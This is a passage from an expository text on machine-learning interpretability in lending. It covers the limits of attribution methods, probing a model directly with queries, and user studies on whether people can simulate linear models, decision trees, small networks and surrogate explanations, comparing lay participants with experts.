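SHAP values are uninformative even for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, because a curve's height at one point does not limit its height elsewhere. The smallest change to an input that reverses a decision is informative, because it guarantees that every smaller change leaves the decision the same. Most software searches for a small change without proving that it is the smallest, so its results usually lack this guarantee.

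The result for gradients is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that a gradient correctly shows whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, although the two seem to conflict. How small the change must be depends on the model. If the slope can change arbitrarily fast, the user doesn't know how far from the case the gradient remains reliable.

Günther and colleagues also prove that the uninformative explanations in the table stay uninformative however many a person collects, as long as the number is finite and the anchors do not overlap. But their standard is strict because it counts only what a person can rule out with certainty, and they leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work. If an anchor holds for 99% of the cases that meet its rule, every case in a given sample could still be an exception. Yet it is useful to know that a random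 applicant who meets the rule has a 99% chance of getting the same decision. A surrogate's measured agreement of 0.94 is useful for the same reason.

Their positive results suggest that a lender can make the same explanations informative now by limiting the depth of the trees or the slopes of the network and telling people what the limit is. Günther and colleagues add that being informative is necessary for an explanation to be useful, but not sufficient.

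### What direct queries can settle

Someone who can run the model can often answer questions about it without an explanation method. To find out whether the applicant's predicted risk would fall if the balance dropped from 50% to 35%, the lender changes that number and runs the model again. A single query is enough to distinguish model A from model B in the table of invented models, which no rule based on their attributions could do.

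Questions about a range of values take more queries. Suppose the lender wants to know the prediction for every balance from 30% to 50%, and runs the model at each whole percentage point. If the predicted probability cannot change by more than one point for each point of balance, the prediction at any balance in between is within half a point of a prediction the lender has seen. An ensemble of trees has no such limit, because its output jumps at thresholds. But the lender can get the whole curve for that applicant by listing the thresholds for balance and running the model once between each neighbouring pair.

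Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a version that uses random queries. To test whether a model is sensitive to a feature, the analyst tries random values within the chosen range and checks whether the output changes. The test never reports an effect that isn't there, and with enough queries it almost always detects a real one if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The impossibility theorem for attributions still holds under the same limit. In one example, the analyst tests whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries detect such an effect more than 90% of the time.

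The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so an analyst could not check every combination of the 23 FICO features in this way. Explanations may help the analyst choose queries. In experiments, *XAudit* (2022) found that giving an auditor explanations as well as decisions substantially reduced the average number of queries needed, for every type of explanation tested. It leaves open what happens when the explanations are approximate or wrong.

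## Testing whether people understand the model

Running a model shows what it does, but not whether anyone understands it. On definitions like those of Miller and of Doshi-Velez and Kim, which depend on human understanding, a model that looks simple may still turn out not to be interpretable. Researchers test this in several ways:

- **Simulation.** The participant predicts the model's output. In forward simulation, they work it out for a given case. In counterfactual simulation, they say how a change to the case would affect the output, or find a change that reverses it.
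- **Error detection.** The model makes a bad prediction, and the researcher checks whether the participant corrects it.
- **Decision quality.** The participant makes a judgment with the model's help, and the researcher compares it with the truth. Researchers often also record reliance, meaning how closely people follow the model. More reliance is an improvement only where the model is more accurate than the person.

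### Apartment prices with and without coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. One version had two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

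The other version kept these numbers and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and for ordinary apartments the two versions gave the same rounded predictions. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model looked rather than from its predictions.

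In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then took a test with twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms, and the model overpriced them because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. The two-feature version valued the two-bathroom apartment at $1.19 million, although it had sold for $649,000.

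The table summarises all four experiments. The reliance column compares people who saw two coefficients with people who used the eight-feature model without seeing any. The last column compares everyone who saw coefficients with everyone who did not.

| Experiment | Participants | Simulation | Reliance on ordinary apartments | Correcting the price of a three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
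| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Best with two visible coefficients | No significant difference | Worse with visible coefficients |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | Best with two visible coefficients | No significant difference | Worse with visible coefficients |
| 3. Own estimate before seeing the model | 1,000 | Not tested | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4. Warning about unusual apartments | 800 | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with visible coefficients, but no significant difference after a warning |

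Seeing the model's coefficients helped people simulate it only when there were two. People who saw eight had the largest simulation errors of any group, including people who saw none, and also made the worst price estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, but it appeared in each of the first two experiments.

On ordinary apartments, participants with a model did better than a group without one, but worse than the model itself. They would have done better by copying its predictions, and seeing two coefficients did not make them copy more. The third experiment measured reliance by the weight of advice:

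|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first guesses $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The results on error detection contradict the common argument that people can catch a model's mistakes if they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. People who could simulate the model well may also have anchored on a price that was too high when they guessed its prediction. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and showed some participants a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. With the warning, people who saw coefficients corrected the model about as well as the others.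 A lender could similarly have its software flag unusual applications, or ask loan officers for their own judgment before showing them the score.

### Trees, weighted sums and small networks

The apartment experiments used only linear models. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared decision trees, logistic regressions and very small neural networks, all trained on artificial data with two to five features. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition question and said they had really tried. Each participant calculated the output of one model of each type, then answered again for a slightly changed input without space to redo the calculation. A guess had a 50% chance of being right on each question.

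| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Trees did best on both questions. Logistic regression beat the networks on the changed input, where the networks' 54% was not significantly better than guessing. On the original input, logistic regression and the networks did not differ significantly.

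The format probably accounts for part of the trees' lead. Participants followed branches on a diagram for a tree, but for a logistic regression they filled in a worksheet of multiplications and then entered a formula with an exponent into a search engine. Whole-number points and a printed conversion table would avoid most of that arithmetic, so the 64% may understate how well people can use a scorecard.

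Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer needs to run each model on each input. People took longer when a model needed more operations, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on a network.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

An operation count treats every step as equally hard. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested whether some kinds of complexity are harder for people than others. They wrote sets of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether it would change if the alien's circumstances changed.

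Six experiments had 150 participants each, but only 367 of the 900 passed the practice questions and remained in the analysis. The table shows how much longer people took to answer correctly with each kind of complexity, as a range across the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the rules | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's result | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
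| One more intermediate concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not significant |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use, such as "thin file" for an applicant with few accounts and a short history. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time than when the rules defined a name for it. Shortening a set of lending rules by defining new terms could therefore make the rules slower to use.

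None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules mostly slowed them down. They also excluded everyone who struggled with the practice questions, which probably made the effect on accuracy look smaller.

### Newer experiments

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, found that the advantage of trees depends on the data. They trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms, and explained each network with a surrogate, either a small tree or a list of weights. The surrogates agreed with the networks on 90% of the test cases. The 340 participants predicted the network's output for 40 cases, sometimes while looking at the explanation and sometimes from memory. They then tried to reverse its output in 40 more cases by changing one feature.

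For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted 78.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. For wine, people working from memory did better if they had learned the weights (72.3%) rather than the tree (63.9%). People using the weights were also more successful at reversing the network's output on wine (43.6% against 26.8%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that weights suited the wine data because its relationships were closer to linear. They had excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so even these simple explanations were probably too hard for many people.

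Some of the failures to reverse an output occurred because the surrogates did not always match the network. A change that reverses the surrogate's output may leave the network's output the same, however well the participant understood the explanation. This could not have happened if the tree or the weights had been the model itself.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an explanation's accuracy affects people's understanding of a model in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They told 200 people that an AI sorted curves into two classes, and showed them curves with the part that supposedly determined the class highlighted. The class actually depended on whether the relevant part of the curve contained a peak or a valley. For each of four groups, the highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant part, and any remaining highlighting fell on an irrelevant part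 next to it. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more.

| Highlighting on the right part | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so highlighting that was 70% right was almost useless. The comparison between highlighting that was 100% right and highlighting that was 85% right was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, many people stayed near 50%. It is unclear why, but part of the difficulty may have been that the highlighting showed them where to look but not what to look for. Fidelity therefore matters, but a lender that has measured it still doesn't know whether applicants will understand the explanation.

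These results support the earlier finding that researchers cannot judge by intuition what people will understand, but they do not support always ranking trees above weighted sums. They also do not settle Rudin's question of whether to use an interpretable model or an explained black box, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared two surrogates and Baer and colleagues did not use a real model.

The way a model is presented can change how people use it, even when the model stays the same. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented one model either as logical rules or as a score. People relied more on the score but made more serious errors with it. When the score had decimal coefficients instead of whole numbers, people behaved much as they did with the rules. Whole-number points make a scorecard easier to calculate, but they may also make people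 trust it too readily.

Some researchers replace human participants with language models, which are cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict another model's output without using the explanation. A high score would then be weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

### Correct simulation and false conclusions

Someone can predict a model's output without knowing how the model works. Some participants in the study by Baer and colleagues predicted the classes accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used.

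Someone can also understand a model completely and still draw a false conclusion about the world. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a model predicts a target y from two features, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ = y − x₂. The best model, x₁ + x₂, recovers y exactly, but it uses x₂, which is unrelated to y. Suppose, for instance, that y is the true temperature, x₂ is how many degrees the wind cools a thermometer, and x₁ is the thermometer's reading.

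In a counterfactual simulation test, a researcher might ask what happens if the reading stays at 15 degrees while the wind's effect rises from 1 degree to 3. The right answer is that the model's output rises from 16 to 18. A participant could get full marks for this answer and still wrongly conclude that windy days are warmer. Wind and true temperature are unrelated here, so if the wind really did pick up, the reading would fall by 2 degrees and the output would not change. To catch the mistake, the researcher would have to ask about the weather as well as the model.

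People's own reports of understanding are even weaker evidence. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses and found that LIME helped people simulate a model of tabular data, but a combined explanation that users rated among the best did not clearly help. In Baer and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct.

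### Lay participants and experts

Most of these participants were members of the public who were paid a few dollars to do an unfamiliar task. They are a reasonable test group for explanations that a lender sends to applicants, but a credit specialist who uses the same scorecard every day might do much better.

The apartment experiments themselves support this objection. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Visible coefficients helped experts looking for weaknesses in the model, though they hindered lay people pricing one apartment at a time. Trained readers may also cope with larger models. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions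 at least as accurately with a decision tree as with a much shorter list of rules.

Transparency may not help even experienced professionals. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied employees of a fashion company. According to MIT Sloan, the employees were less likely to accept the model's recommendations when they could see how it worked, possibly because people overestimate how well they understand a model they can see.

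Post-hoc explanations have had some success with doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 34 studies that measured clinical decisions, of which 23 reported better diagnoses and four found no significant change. Most of the studies made before-and-after comparisons, so some of the gains may have come from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a better-controlled comparison by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists who saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw only the black box's output. This is good evidence that an explained black box can be better than an unexplained one, but it does not show how either compares with an interpretable model.

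A lender should test its own loan officers on realistic applications, including some that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which the same analysts review cases with and without explanations in the same screen layout. Recording accuracy, confidence and time shows whether an explanation makes people more confident without improving their decisions.

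If each officer answered only one question, the test would need about 190 officers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Slack and colleagues found between trees (77%) and logistic regression (64%). Few lenders have that many officers, but each officer can review dozens of cases, as long as the analysis accounts for one person's answers tending to be alike.
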